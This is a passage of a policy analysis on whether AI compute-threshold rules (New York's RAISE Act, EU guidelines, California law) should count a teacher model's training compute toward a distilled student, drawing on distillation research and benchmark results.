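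The study's advice on models assembled from existing ones also contains a possible compromise. A developer might combine ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parts for any given token. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest contributor, 10^25 FLOP, to avoid overstating what the combination can do. The guidelines appear to require the full 10^26. None of these documents proposes using the largest figure for distillation, but a student could be assigned the larger of its own total and its teacher's. It would then fall on the same side of every threshold as under status inheritance, unless its own compute took it over one, and the regulator would still have a number to record.

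### New York's distillation clause

New York's lawmakers dealt with distillation explicitly from the start. The first version of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate published in March 2025, already defined the term. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a later version that December, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in which a model could qualify as a "frontier model" in either of two ways:

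- its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute; or
- its developer produced it by applying knowledge distillation to a model of that kind, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The second is status inheritance with a minimum cost, and it extends for only one generation.

The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, "or the output of a larger artificial intelligence model", to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This wording narrows the clause. A developer who used the teacher only to score answers in reinforcement learning could argue that the technique was not supervised learning, and a student model as large as its teacher would not qualify.

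The wording about capabilities is the most awkward part. If a student is much weaker than its teacher, the developer has not "distilled" anything in the legal sense. This sensibly exempts students that pose little of the teacher's risk, but the developer can't be sure whether the clause applies until it has a finished student to test. The act also left open how similar the capabilities had to be, and on which tasks.

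The $5 million figure was also narrow, because the act defined compute cost as the cost of a model's final training run at average published US cloud computing prices. Failed attempts would not count, and neither would generation compute unless it formed part of that run.

At an assumed $3 per GPU hour and the per-GPU speed Meta reported for Behemoth's training, $5 million buys about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The student in the worked example would cost only about $100,000, far below the $5 million minimum. Maverick's 2.38 million GPU hours would cost about $7 million and Scout's 5 million about $15 million, so both would meet it. However, neither would have been a frontier model, because Behemoth's training used less than 10^26 FLOP.

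Because the minimum was set in dollars, the clause would also have exempted increasingly capable student models over time. As computing gets cheaper, $5 million pays for a larger training run.

### Who would have had to comply

Some lawyers thought the clause would burden small companies. Burgher Gray's *New Yorks Raise Act A Critical Assessment* (2026) calls it a "trap" and describes a startup with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write safety protocols for disasters that kill or seriously injure a hundred people.

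The signed text doesn't support this. The startup's student could be a frontier model, but the act's duties fell only on a "large developer". This meant a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. A company that only distilled would have needed about twenty students at $5 million each to reach that total. The confusion is understandable because law firms summarised the test differently. Davis Wright Tremaine list the $5 million among the criteria for being a large developer, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a $5 million minimum for a single model alongside the $100 million total.

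In practice, the clause would mostly have covered companies that had already trained very large models. That made it a reasonable way to address an "incognito" teacher, where one company trains a large model and sells only the student. It would have done almost nothing about developers who distil from somebody else's chatbot.

Before deploying the student, a large developer covered by the clause had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy the student at all if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

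The act also required a developer's protocol to describe how the developer would test whether its model could be "used to create another frontier model" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. An expensive student was itself a frontier model, so the teacher's developer had a reason to examine the risk of distillation. The act's definition of "deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except to train or develop that model or to evaluate frontier models. Those exceptions don't clearly cover using a teacher to train a different model, so an unreleased teacher may have counted as deployed as soon as it was used to train a student.

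### The repeal

Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. City & State New York (2025), a political news outlet, described the governor's proposed amendments as a complete rewrite. Legislators resisted at first, then won some changes and agreed to adopt much of California's language the following year. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

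The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the entire earlier article. The new text defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose own training used more than 10^26 operations. It omits the $100 million cost test and all references to distillation.

None of the explanations on record is specifically about distillation. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The agreed changes that the firm reproduces from the memo concern published safety frameworks, incident reports and a new state office. The findings in the amending bill cover catastrophic risk, disclosure and timely reporting. Burgher Gray's criticism, dated 20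 January 2026, could not have prompted the change because legislators had introduced the amending bill two weeks earlier.

New York most likely lost its distillation clause by copying California's definition, which had none. If so, the repeal is weak evidence that status inheritance is unworkable. No published account describes lawmakers weighing the clause on its merits.

Because of the repeal, some distilled models no longer count as frontier models. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then a student with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost well above $5 million. The student would have counted as a frontier model under the 2025 text if its capabilities were similar to the teacher's, but under the 2026 text only the teacher does.

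New York still has some oversight of such a teacher if it is only used internally. A developer that meets the new revenue test must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the amended act requires no transparency report for the student.

### Weights still carry compute

The amended act has an inheritance rule, but not one for model outputs. The 10^26 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that fine-tunes its own model therefore cannot restart the count at zero. The same wording could cover a student pruned from its teacher, because removing layers and retraining the rest is arguably a material modification. Applying the wording to a student with fresh weights would be a stretch.

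New York took this approach from California. DLA Piper (2025) compared California's SB 53 with New York's original RAISE Act and found no concept of knowledge distillation in California's definition. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's compute total includes fine-tuning.

California's legislature had tried a different approach in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, the bill had a main threshold for new models and a second one for further development of a model that was already covered. As with New York's distillation clause, a new model could qualify more easily because of the model it came from, but SB 1047 would have applied this to developers who continued training an existing model rather than those who trained a new model on an existing one's outputs. Casper and colleagues see the appeal of a second threshold, because modest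 further work on a very capable model can change what it can do, but they don't recommend how regulators should handle such cases.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 guidance leads to much the same place, because it treats a frozen teacher as a separately trained network.

Basing the rule on whether weights are reused has practical advantages. A developer who reuses weights has the earlier model and can often find out how it was trained, whereas a developer who collects text from a chatbot may know nothing about the model behind it. Lawmakers can also identify a single object that passes from one model to the next. But weight reuse doesn't track capability very closely. The law could treat two equally capable students of the same teacher differently because one began as a pruned copy and the other began from random numbers.

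### What each instrument counts

| Instrument | Status | What counts for a distilled student | Teacher's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Industry guidance, 2024 | Own run, plus networks trained jointly with it | Left out by implication |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Own run, with a second threshold for further development of a covered model | No rule for distillation |
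| EU consultation paper | Draft, April 2025 | Own run, generated data and the training of reused weights | Not mentioned |
| EU guidelines, for the 10^25 line | Non-binding, July 2025 | Own run, non-public generated data and the training of reused weights | Excluded |
| Erben and colleagues | Expert advice, 2025 | Own run and a frozen teacher's probabilities, but not its text | Excluded, unless the two models train each other |
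| California SB 53 | Enacted, 2025 | Own run, including fine-tuning | No rule for distillation |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Signed December 2025, since replaced | Cost of the final training run, if above $5 million | Not added, but the student takes the teacher's status |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Signed March 2026, effective January 2027 | Own run, plus the original training of any model the developer modifies | No rule for distillation |

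## How much of the teacher's capability reaches the student?

Full inheritance treats a teacher's training compute as a sign of what its student can do. This works only if the teacher's compute predicts the teacher's capability and enough of that capability reaches the student.

A teacher's training compute is only a loose guide to its capability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Under full inheritance, a student that learned from the model before this stage would inherit about five-sixths as much compute as one that learned from it afterward, even though the earlier teacher solved only a fifth as many problems.

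Researchers have studied the step from teacher to student in much more detail.

### A scaling law for students

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled experiment. The team, mostly at Apple, trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on text the teacher had not been trained on. In one set of runs, six teachers each taught students of many sizes. In another, the students stayed the same while the teacher's size and training text varied.

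They measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. For ordinary training, the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens follows

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g,

where E is the error that no model can remove and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger model or more text shrinks the bracket, with diminishing returns. For a student, they fitted

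L_student = L_teacher + M × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g,

where N and D now refer to the student and the exponents have new values. A very large student with unlimited text would end up with its teacher's loss. Any other student falls short by an amount that depends on its own size and text, multiplied by M, which captures how hard the teacher is to mimic:

M = L_teacher^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_teacher / (d × L_alone))^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

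Here L_alone is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d and f are constants. The law predicted the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

In Busbridge and colleagues' law, the teacher's size and training text affect the student only through the teacher's loss. This matters for full inheritance because teachers can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute. For example, a small teacher trained for a very long time uses more compute than a well-proportioned one. The law predicts equally good students from both, but additive inheritance would assign a higher compute total to the small teacher's students.

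### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

In the formula, improving the teacher lowers L_teacher, which helps the student, but raises M, because a better teacher is harder to mimic. At first the student gains overall, but once the teacher is far enough ahead of what the student could learn alone, M rises faster than L_teacher falls and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

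Busbridge and colleagues found that the mismatch between the teacher's and student's probabilities grew steadily as the teacher improved. They attribute the mismatch to learning capacity, meaning both what the student can represent and how well training can find it. Learning capacity depends only partly on size, so a small student that trains for longer can make use of a better teacher.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) later compared students of a 14-billion-parameter teacher with students of a 72-billion-parameter one, and found a capacity gap on some tasks but not others. On a test of formal fallacies, the two teachers' scores were fairly far apart, but the stronger teacher did not consistently produce better students. *DOPD* (2026), reviewing earlier work, also concludes that transfer does not rise steadily with teacher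 strength.

Even equally strong teachers can produce different students. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two 8-billion-parameter teachers with average accuracies of 58.98% and 58.92%. The second had received extra training to keep its reasoning short. Students scored 58.96% with the first teacher and 56.88% with the second, a small difference that teacher compute alone would not be enough to predict. The gap probably arose because compressed reasoning is hard for a smaller model to reproduce.

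In some of Busbridge and colleagues' runs, the student finished with a lower loss than its teacher. A regulator therefore can't treat the teacher's test results as a strict upper limit on the student's capability.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues also asked whether a developer with a fixed compute budget should distill at all. The answer depends on what the budget has to cover.

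- If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up.
- If the budget must also cover the teacher's training, and the teacher has only one student, ordinary training always gives a better model of the same size.

The second result matters for additive inheritance because that budget is the student's inherited total. Spending the whole total on ordinary training of a model of the student's size would give a lower loss, so the inherited total overstates the capability of every student the law describes. Counting only the compute from the student's own run understates it whenever distillation was worth doing.

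Busbridge and colleagues find this unsurprising, since otherwise training a teacher and distilling it into a student would beat training the student directly on the data with the same total compute. Developers still distill because the teacher has other uses or because they want several students from it.

The law is limited evidence about frontier models. The largest model studied had 12.6 billion parameters, and the law predicts loss on web text, which is only indirectly related to skill at mathematics or hacking. It also doesn't cover students that learn from text the teacher wrote, and results for those students have changed a lot since 2023.

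### The imitation models of 2023

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT from its answers mostly failed. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On tests of knowledge and coding, however, the imitations were no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse.

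Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better than imitating it broadly. On a test of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation, 15 after training on general conversations, and 27 after training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions. ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its capability from pre-training, and that open-source developers should work on better base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

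Base models did improve, and developers also began to train students on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a student with 3 billion parameters scored 0.76% on grade-school word problems before training on them and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. Adding reasoning traces from three commercial models to the training data raised its score to between 52% and 55%.

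Much of that gain may come from learning to write out the working at all, which a weaker teacher could also have taught. On harder competition problems, training on answers alone raised the student's score from 1% to 11%, while training on the traces raised it only to 12–16%.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known results with teacher-written reasoning come from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model to produce 800,000 examples and trained six existing Qwen and Llama models on them. The students had no reinforcement learning of their own. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores:

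| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science | LiveCodeBench (coding) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
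| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (teacher)** | **79.8** | **97.3** | **71.5** | **65.9** | **2029** |

All six students had the same teacher and would inherit the same teacher compute, yet their AIME scores range from 28.9% to 72.6%. Model size explains much of this difference. The starting model matters too, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama student on AIME and in competitive programming.

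How far a student trails its teacher also depends on the test. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems on which most of these models do well, but only 26% of R1's score on coding. A regulator who looked only at the mathematics result could think that the student had acquired nearly all of R1's capability.

The larger students are much closer to R1. A fair comparison has to account for what they could already do, so a common measure is the share of the original gap between student and teacher that distillation closed. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, a reasonable stand-in for the 32-billion-parameter student before distillation, scored 26.7% on AIME and 49.0% on the science questions. Measured from those scores, distillation closed about 86% of the gap on AIME and 58% on science.

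DeepSeek also ran the experiment that best supports counting the teacher's compute. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of distillation. That model scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on coding, while the distilled student of the same size scored 72.6% and 57.2%. DeepSeek says the reinforcement-learning approach needs enormous computing power. If a regulator counted only the compute used in each model's own training, the weaker model would probably have the higher total.

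The result doesn't show that students depend on their teachers for everything that comes later. DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the students substantially. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the real jumps in capability. If so, those jumps come from the student's own compute.

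### A thousand examples

The hardest case for full inheritance is a student that learned very little from its teacher but improved a great deal. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each. They then picked 1,000 difficult, varied and well-formatted examples and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

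| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, after 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with extra thinking time | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (teacher) | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |

Without the extra thinking time, s1 closed 70% of the gap to its teacher on AIME. This measure is noisy because each problem is worth 3.3 points and the teacher was only three problems ahead of s1.

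Fine-tuning s1 took seven GPU hours, or about 10^19 FLOP at the speed per GPU that Meta reported for Behemoth's training. If Gemini's training took 10^25 FLOP, s1 would inherit a million times that much compute under full inheritance.

Training on more examples hardly helped in this case, although the Frontier Model Forum says that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can get from the teacher and partly on the compute available for training. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 GPU hours, the model got one more AIME problem right and barely changed on the other tests. The choice of examples mattered more. A model trained on a thousand examples picked at random scored 36.7% on AIME.

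The examples did not all have to be correct, either. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. This fits Muennighoff and colleagues' hypothesis that Qwen had already learned to reason during pre-training and the examples merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further, treating the result as showing that reasoning is latent in the pre-trained weights. If so, most of the compute behind s1's ability went into training Qwen, and existing rules for reused weights already cover that compute.

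I would expect any competent teacher to do equally well if activation were the whole story. The results for other 32-billion-parameter students suggest otherwise:

| Teacher | Teacher's AIME score | Student | Examples | Student's AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0 | s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 |
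| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | R1's Qwen 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6 |

Better teachers had better students, and s1 beat Sky-T1 with far fewer examples. Muennighoff and colleagues also report that a follow-up version of s1, which used R1's reasoning, did better than the original. Four students and one 30-problem exam are thin evidence, but they suggest that the teacher's ability matters even when the student learns from few examples. The teacher's ability is not the same as its compute, though, and QwQ, for example, is no larger than its student.

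In a counterexample from finance, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla's *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (2026) found that a model trained on its own outputs matched one trained on the outputs of a more advanced Chinese model. Their company sells such specialised models, so it has an interest in the result.

### Skills transfer more easily than facts

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) helps explain why students do so well on mathematics. It studies a popular method in which the student writes its own answer and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns at each step. Tang and Yang built an artificial world that clearly separated facts from skills. The facts were entries in random lookup tables, which a model can only memorise. The skill was combining several lookups in a branching calculation, when the student had only learned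 to chain them.

Some teachers were given extra facts and others an extra skill, and they were then distilled into four small models. Students of the skilled teacher solved 79% of branching problems with structures they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for a control. Students of the knowledgeable teacher answered only 13% of questions about the new facts, and only 0.5% of longer problems that required a new fact at every step.

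The cause was the loss function. Classic distillation weights each token's loss by the teacher's probability, so a student that gives the right answer almost no probability receives a large penalty. The on-policy method usually weights by the *student's* probability, so the same mistake receives almost no penalty. When Tang and Yang switched to the classic weighting, accuracy on new facts rose from 11% to 54% for one model and from 33% to 94% for another.

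The pattern was similar on real questions. A teacher model that had learned 809 facts from 2026 answered 85% of questions about them, but its student's score went from 11% to 10%. A mathematics teacher model scored 44% on competition problems, and its student improved from 17% to 24%, closing about a quarter of the gap. The teachers were the same size as their students, so the experiment doesn't test how much of a large model's knowledge a small one can hold.

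*AgentArk* (2026) found the same tendency with another method, distilling several cooperating agents into one model. The gains were largest on multi-step arithmetic and smallest on medical questions that rely on specialised facts. If large teachers get much of their broad knowledge from pre-training, as Gudibande and colleagues argued, then distillation can fail to transfer a good part of the capability that compute produced.

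Even the skills may transfer imperfectly. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distilled models often fail the reverse of problems they can solve. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured how closely models' reasoning tracked how hard people find the problems. R1's distilled students had become good at R1's tests without coming to reason much like R1. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for the students, and 0.53 for the models the students started from.

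### Narrow tasks and broad ones

The highest recovery rates in 2026 come from narrow tasks. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) used the combined scores of five frontier models to train an 8-billion-parameter student to predict which parts of a document readers pay attention to. The student kept 90% of the five models' combined advantage over a simple baseline, and a 150-million-parameter student kept 63%. Additive inheritance would assign the training compute of all five models to a student that only scores sentences.

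Results can also vary widely within one task. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student with under a billion parameters, trained to summarise text, closed 92% of the gap to its teacher on summary length but only 12% on faithfulness to the source.

Some transfer requires no training. *D-Skill* (2026) turned a teacher's records of its work into written instructions, which a weaker model read while working. On a spreadsheet test, this raised one model's score from 28.0% to 71.7%, compared with the teacher's 79.3%. Across two kinds of agent task, the instructions closed 83–95% of the gap between the weaker model and the teacher. The weaker model's weights never changed, so a count of its training compute would not reflect the gain, even if the teacher's compute were included.

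Evidence on broad capability is more contested. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. This example is hard to interpret as a test of distillation, because a developer who distills from a rival also does plenty of its own training.

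Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged", with large gains in areas where a developer lacks its own training pipeline. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up, and that overtaking takes better algorithms or data. Both are consistent with the controlled results. A teacher can save its student's developer a lot of work in one area, but the size of that saving is weak evidence of the student's abilities in other areas.

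### Which count is further off

Teacher compute is a fair guide to a student's capability when the student is large, the teaching is extensive and the tests measure reasoning, as with R1's students of 32 and 70 billion parameters. It overstates the capability of small students and, most of all, narrow ones. Excluding teacher compute avoids those errors but can understate a strong student's capability.

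Suppose a student performs as well as an undistilled model trained with *s* times the compute of the student's own run. Counting only the student's own run then gives a figure that is too low by a factor of *s*. If the additive total is *R* times the student's own run, it is too high by a factor of *R/s*. The two errors are equal when *s* is the square root of *R*.

| Student | Own run (FLOP) | With the teacher (FLOP) | Saving at which the errors are equal |
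|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter worked example | 4.8 × 10^22 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 28× |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 4.9× |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.7× |

If distillation saves 2.5× compute, as in the MiniLLM experiments, the compute of each student's own training run is the closer estimate for all three students. If it saves tenfold, as Pistillo and Villalobos assume, the additive total is closer for Maverick and Scout. The small student's own run is still closer in that case, because it is only 10 times too low, while the additive total is about 80 times too high.

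Leaving out the teacher's compute seems least justified when the student learns from reasoning data. Of DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter models, the distilled one scored 26 points higher on AIME despite using less training compute of its own. Yet s1, which also learned from a teacher's reasoning, scored about the same as QwQ-32B-Preview, a model of the same size whose developer hasn't disclosed how it was trained. For s1, counting only Qwen's pre-training and the seven GPU hours of fine-tuning may be about right.

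On present evidence, leaving out the teacher's training compute is usually more accurate than additive inheritance for small students, but it can be less accurate for large students that learn from a much better reasoner. Leaving it out mostly makes distilled models look weaker than they are, whereas additive inheritance makes them look stronger, often by a factor of ten or more.

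## Does the rule count one teacher's training run many times?

The rule counts a teacher's training run more than once whenever the teacher has more than one student. Under additive inheritance, each student's total includes all of the teacher's training run, so adding up the students' totals counts that run once per student. Whether this is an error depends on what the figure is for.

### Five students of one teacher

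Suppose the developer of the 405-billion-parameter teacher trains five identical students instead of one, and runs the teacher afresh for each.

| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Teacher's training | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| One student's own run and generation compute | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| One student's inherited total | 3.88 × 10^25 |
| Sum of the five inherited totals | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| What the teacher and five students together used | 4.2 × 10^25 |

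The sum is about 4.6 times too high. It exceeds 10^26 FLOP, although the whole project used less than 5 × 10^25. If a registry also listed the teacher separately, its total would be 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.5 times the real figure.

For *n* students, with T for the teacher's training and S for each student's own run plus generation compute, the overcount is

n × (T + S) / (T + n × S).

While the students use little compute compared with their teacher, the overcount stays close to *n*. With ten students, it is 8.3. It can never pass (T + S) / S, which is about 45 here, because as students are added, their own compute comes to make up most of the real total. If the developer saves compute by storing the teacher's probabilities and training all five students on them, the real total falls to 3.9 × 10^25 and the overcount rises slightly, to almost 5.

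### Why a threshold test can live with this

A defender of full inheritance can reply that a regulator compares each model's total with the threshold separately and never adds totals across models.

The reply is a good one because the fifth student learns as much from the teacher as the first did. If the teacher's training is a reason to look closely at one student, it is an equally good reason to look closely at the others. The European Commission's guidelines already accept the same repetition for weights, since five companies that build on one open-weight model would each include its training run. A regulator could instead divide the teacher's compute among its students. But each of five students would then be assigned about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, and each share would shrink as more students were trained.

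The defence only covers tests of single models, though, and regulators will want to do other things with the figures.

### Where the repetition misleads

Carbon accounting has the same problem. A company's Scope 3 emissions come from its supply chain and the use of its products, excluding its own operations and the energy it buys. Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting* points out that many companies report the same emissions as their own Scope 3, which tends to make those emissions look larger than emissions counted once. It also objects that Scope 3 counts a product's lifetime emissions in a single year's total.

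Inherited compute can be counted in the wrong country and the wrong year. If developers in five countries each trained one of the students, each country would appear to have used 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the work on its student took less than 10^24. If the teacher had been trained two years earlier, its compute would also be counted in the wrong year.

Double counting can easily happen with Epoch AI's database of AI models. According to *Estimation*, Epoch's guide to the database, a model's training-compute figure includes the compute used to train any pretrained base model it builds on. That is reasonable for a reader who looks up one model, but a researcher who adds up these figures counts a popular base model's compute again for every fine-tuned version on the list.

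The rule also distorts rankings, even though they don't add up compute across models. Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. The five 8-billion-parameter students could take all five places if models were ranked by inherited totals, since each would have a higher figure than its teacher. A model trained from scratch the following week with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would then miss the list.

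Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators might keep the legal threshold a fixed distance below the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. If regulators mistakenly treated inherited totals as training runs in that formula, the threshold would rise even though no one had done a larger run.

Some laws also add up a developer's spending, as New York's original RAISE Act did with its $100 million test. That test used the cost of final training runs, so it didn't count any run more than once. A similar test based on inherited FLOP would count one teacher's training run five times if a developer distilled five students from it.

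Casper and colleagues raise the related possibility of regulating developers or "model families" instead of individual models when the models are very similar. They leave the details to others. For the example family, the right figure would be 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which counts the teacher's training compute once.

| Use | Suitable figure |
|---|---|
| Testing one model against a threshold | Inherited total, if the law has adopted inheritance |
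| Describing what went into one model | Inherited total, with its parts shown |
| Totalling compute for a developer, country or registry | Own runs and generation compute only |
| Checking reports against records of computing hardware | Own runs and generation compute only |
| Ranking training runs or tracking their growth | Own runs only |
| Totalling a model family | Each distinct run once |

### Separate columns

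Most of the trouble goes away if developers report own and inherited compute separately. For the five students, a registry could look like this:

| Model | Teacher | Own run | Generation compute | Inherited | Total for threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | None | 3.79 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| Each of five students | The model above | 4.8 × 10^22 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 3.79 × 10^25 | 3.88 × 10^25 |
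| Sum of all six | – | 3.81 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 | Do not sum | Do not sum |

The two columns that a regulator may add come to 4.2 × 10^25, the correct total. Generation compute needs its own column because the student's developer may not have generated the text. If the developer bought it from another company's chatbot, the computation ran on that company's hardware, and a national total should count it there.

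The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose would supply most of this information. For each activity, a developer would describe the work, justify any estimates and exemptions, show the calculation and give the final compute. But the reports lack an identifier for each training run, so a regulator who receives two reports that each list an inherited 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP can't tell whether they refer to the same teacher.

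One risk is that the data will be incomplete. Epoch AI's database has nearly the right layout, with fields for a model's base and its fine-tuning compute. It names a base for 709 of its 3,731 models but gives fine-tuning compute for only 260, so at least 449 models have a named base and no figure for the compute their developers added. Nobody has to report anything to Epoch AI, but a regulator could make these fields compulsory.

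### Several teachers for one student

The same run can also be counted several times in one student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos already describe distillation from "multiple small models" as well as from one large one, and in 2026 this became a common way to finish a large model. The developer trains a general model, turns several copies of it into specialists, each in one area, and distils all the specialists into one student. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, covering areas such as mathematics, coding, search and safety. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten.

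Using more teachers doesn't necessarily increase generation compute. Upstage sends each prompt to just one of its twelve specialists, so together they process about as much text as a single teacher would. But the inherited compute multiplies, because each specialist's total includes the training compute of the general model it came from.

A regulator could combine the teachers' totals in three ways:

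- **Sum:** add every teacher's inherited total.
- **Maximum:** use only the largest.
- **Each distinct run once:** list every training run behind any of the teachers, strike out repeats, and add the rest.

By the standard formula, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (49 billion active parameters, 33 trillion tokens) and 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Solar Open 2 (15 billion active parameters, about 12 trillion tokens). The table assumes that making each specialist took another 5% of its model's pre-training compute. The 5% is a guess, between the roughly 1% that Erben and colleagues estimate for Llama 3 405B's supervised fine-tuning and the roughly 20% that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took. The table also assumes eleven teachers for DeepSeek and leaves out the final distillation.

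| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Solar Open 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Maximum | 1.02 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Each distinct run once | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Simple addition puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, and Solar Open 2 over the EU's 10^25 threshold. Neither model crosses its threshold under the other rules. A defender who tests only one model at a time could accept the five students' totals, but these totals are wrong even by that standard, because most of the compute they count never took place.

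Training can also be counted twice when a model teaches itself. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used an earlier saved copy of the student as the teacher for areas that no specialist covered, to stop the student from forgetting them. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would count that copy's pre-training once as the student's own and again as its teacher's.

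The recursive formula for additive inheritance therefore needs a correction once teachers share ancestors:

**inherited total = sum of the compute of every distinct run in the student's lineage**

This gives the same answer as before when there is a single teacher and no repeated ancestors. Here a "run" includes generating training data. The run identifiers that prevent double counting across a registry would also prevent it within a model, including along a chain of models.

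### How the Commission's experts count combined models

Erben and colleagues faced much the same choice for models that developers build out of other models' weights. They don't use one rule throughout:

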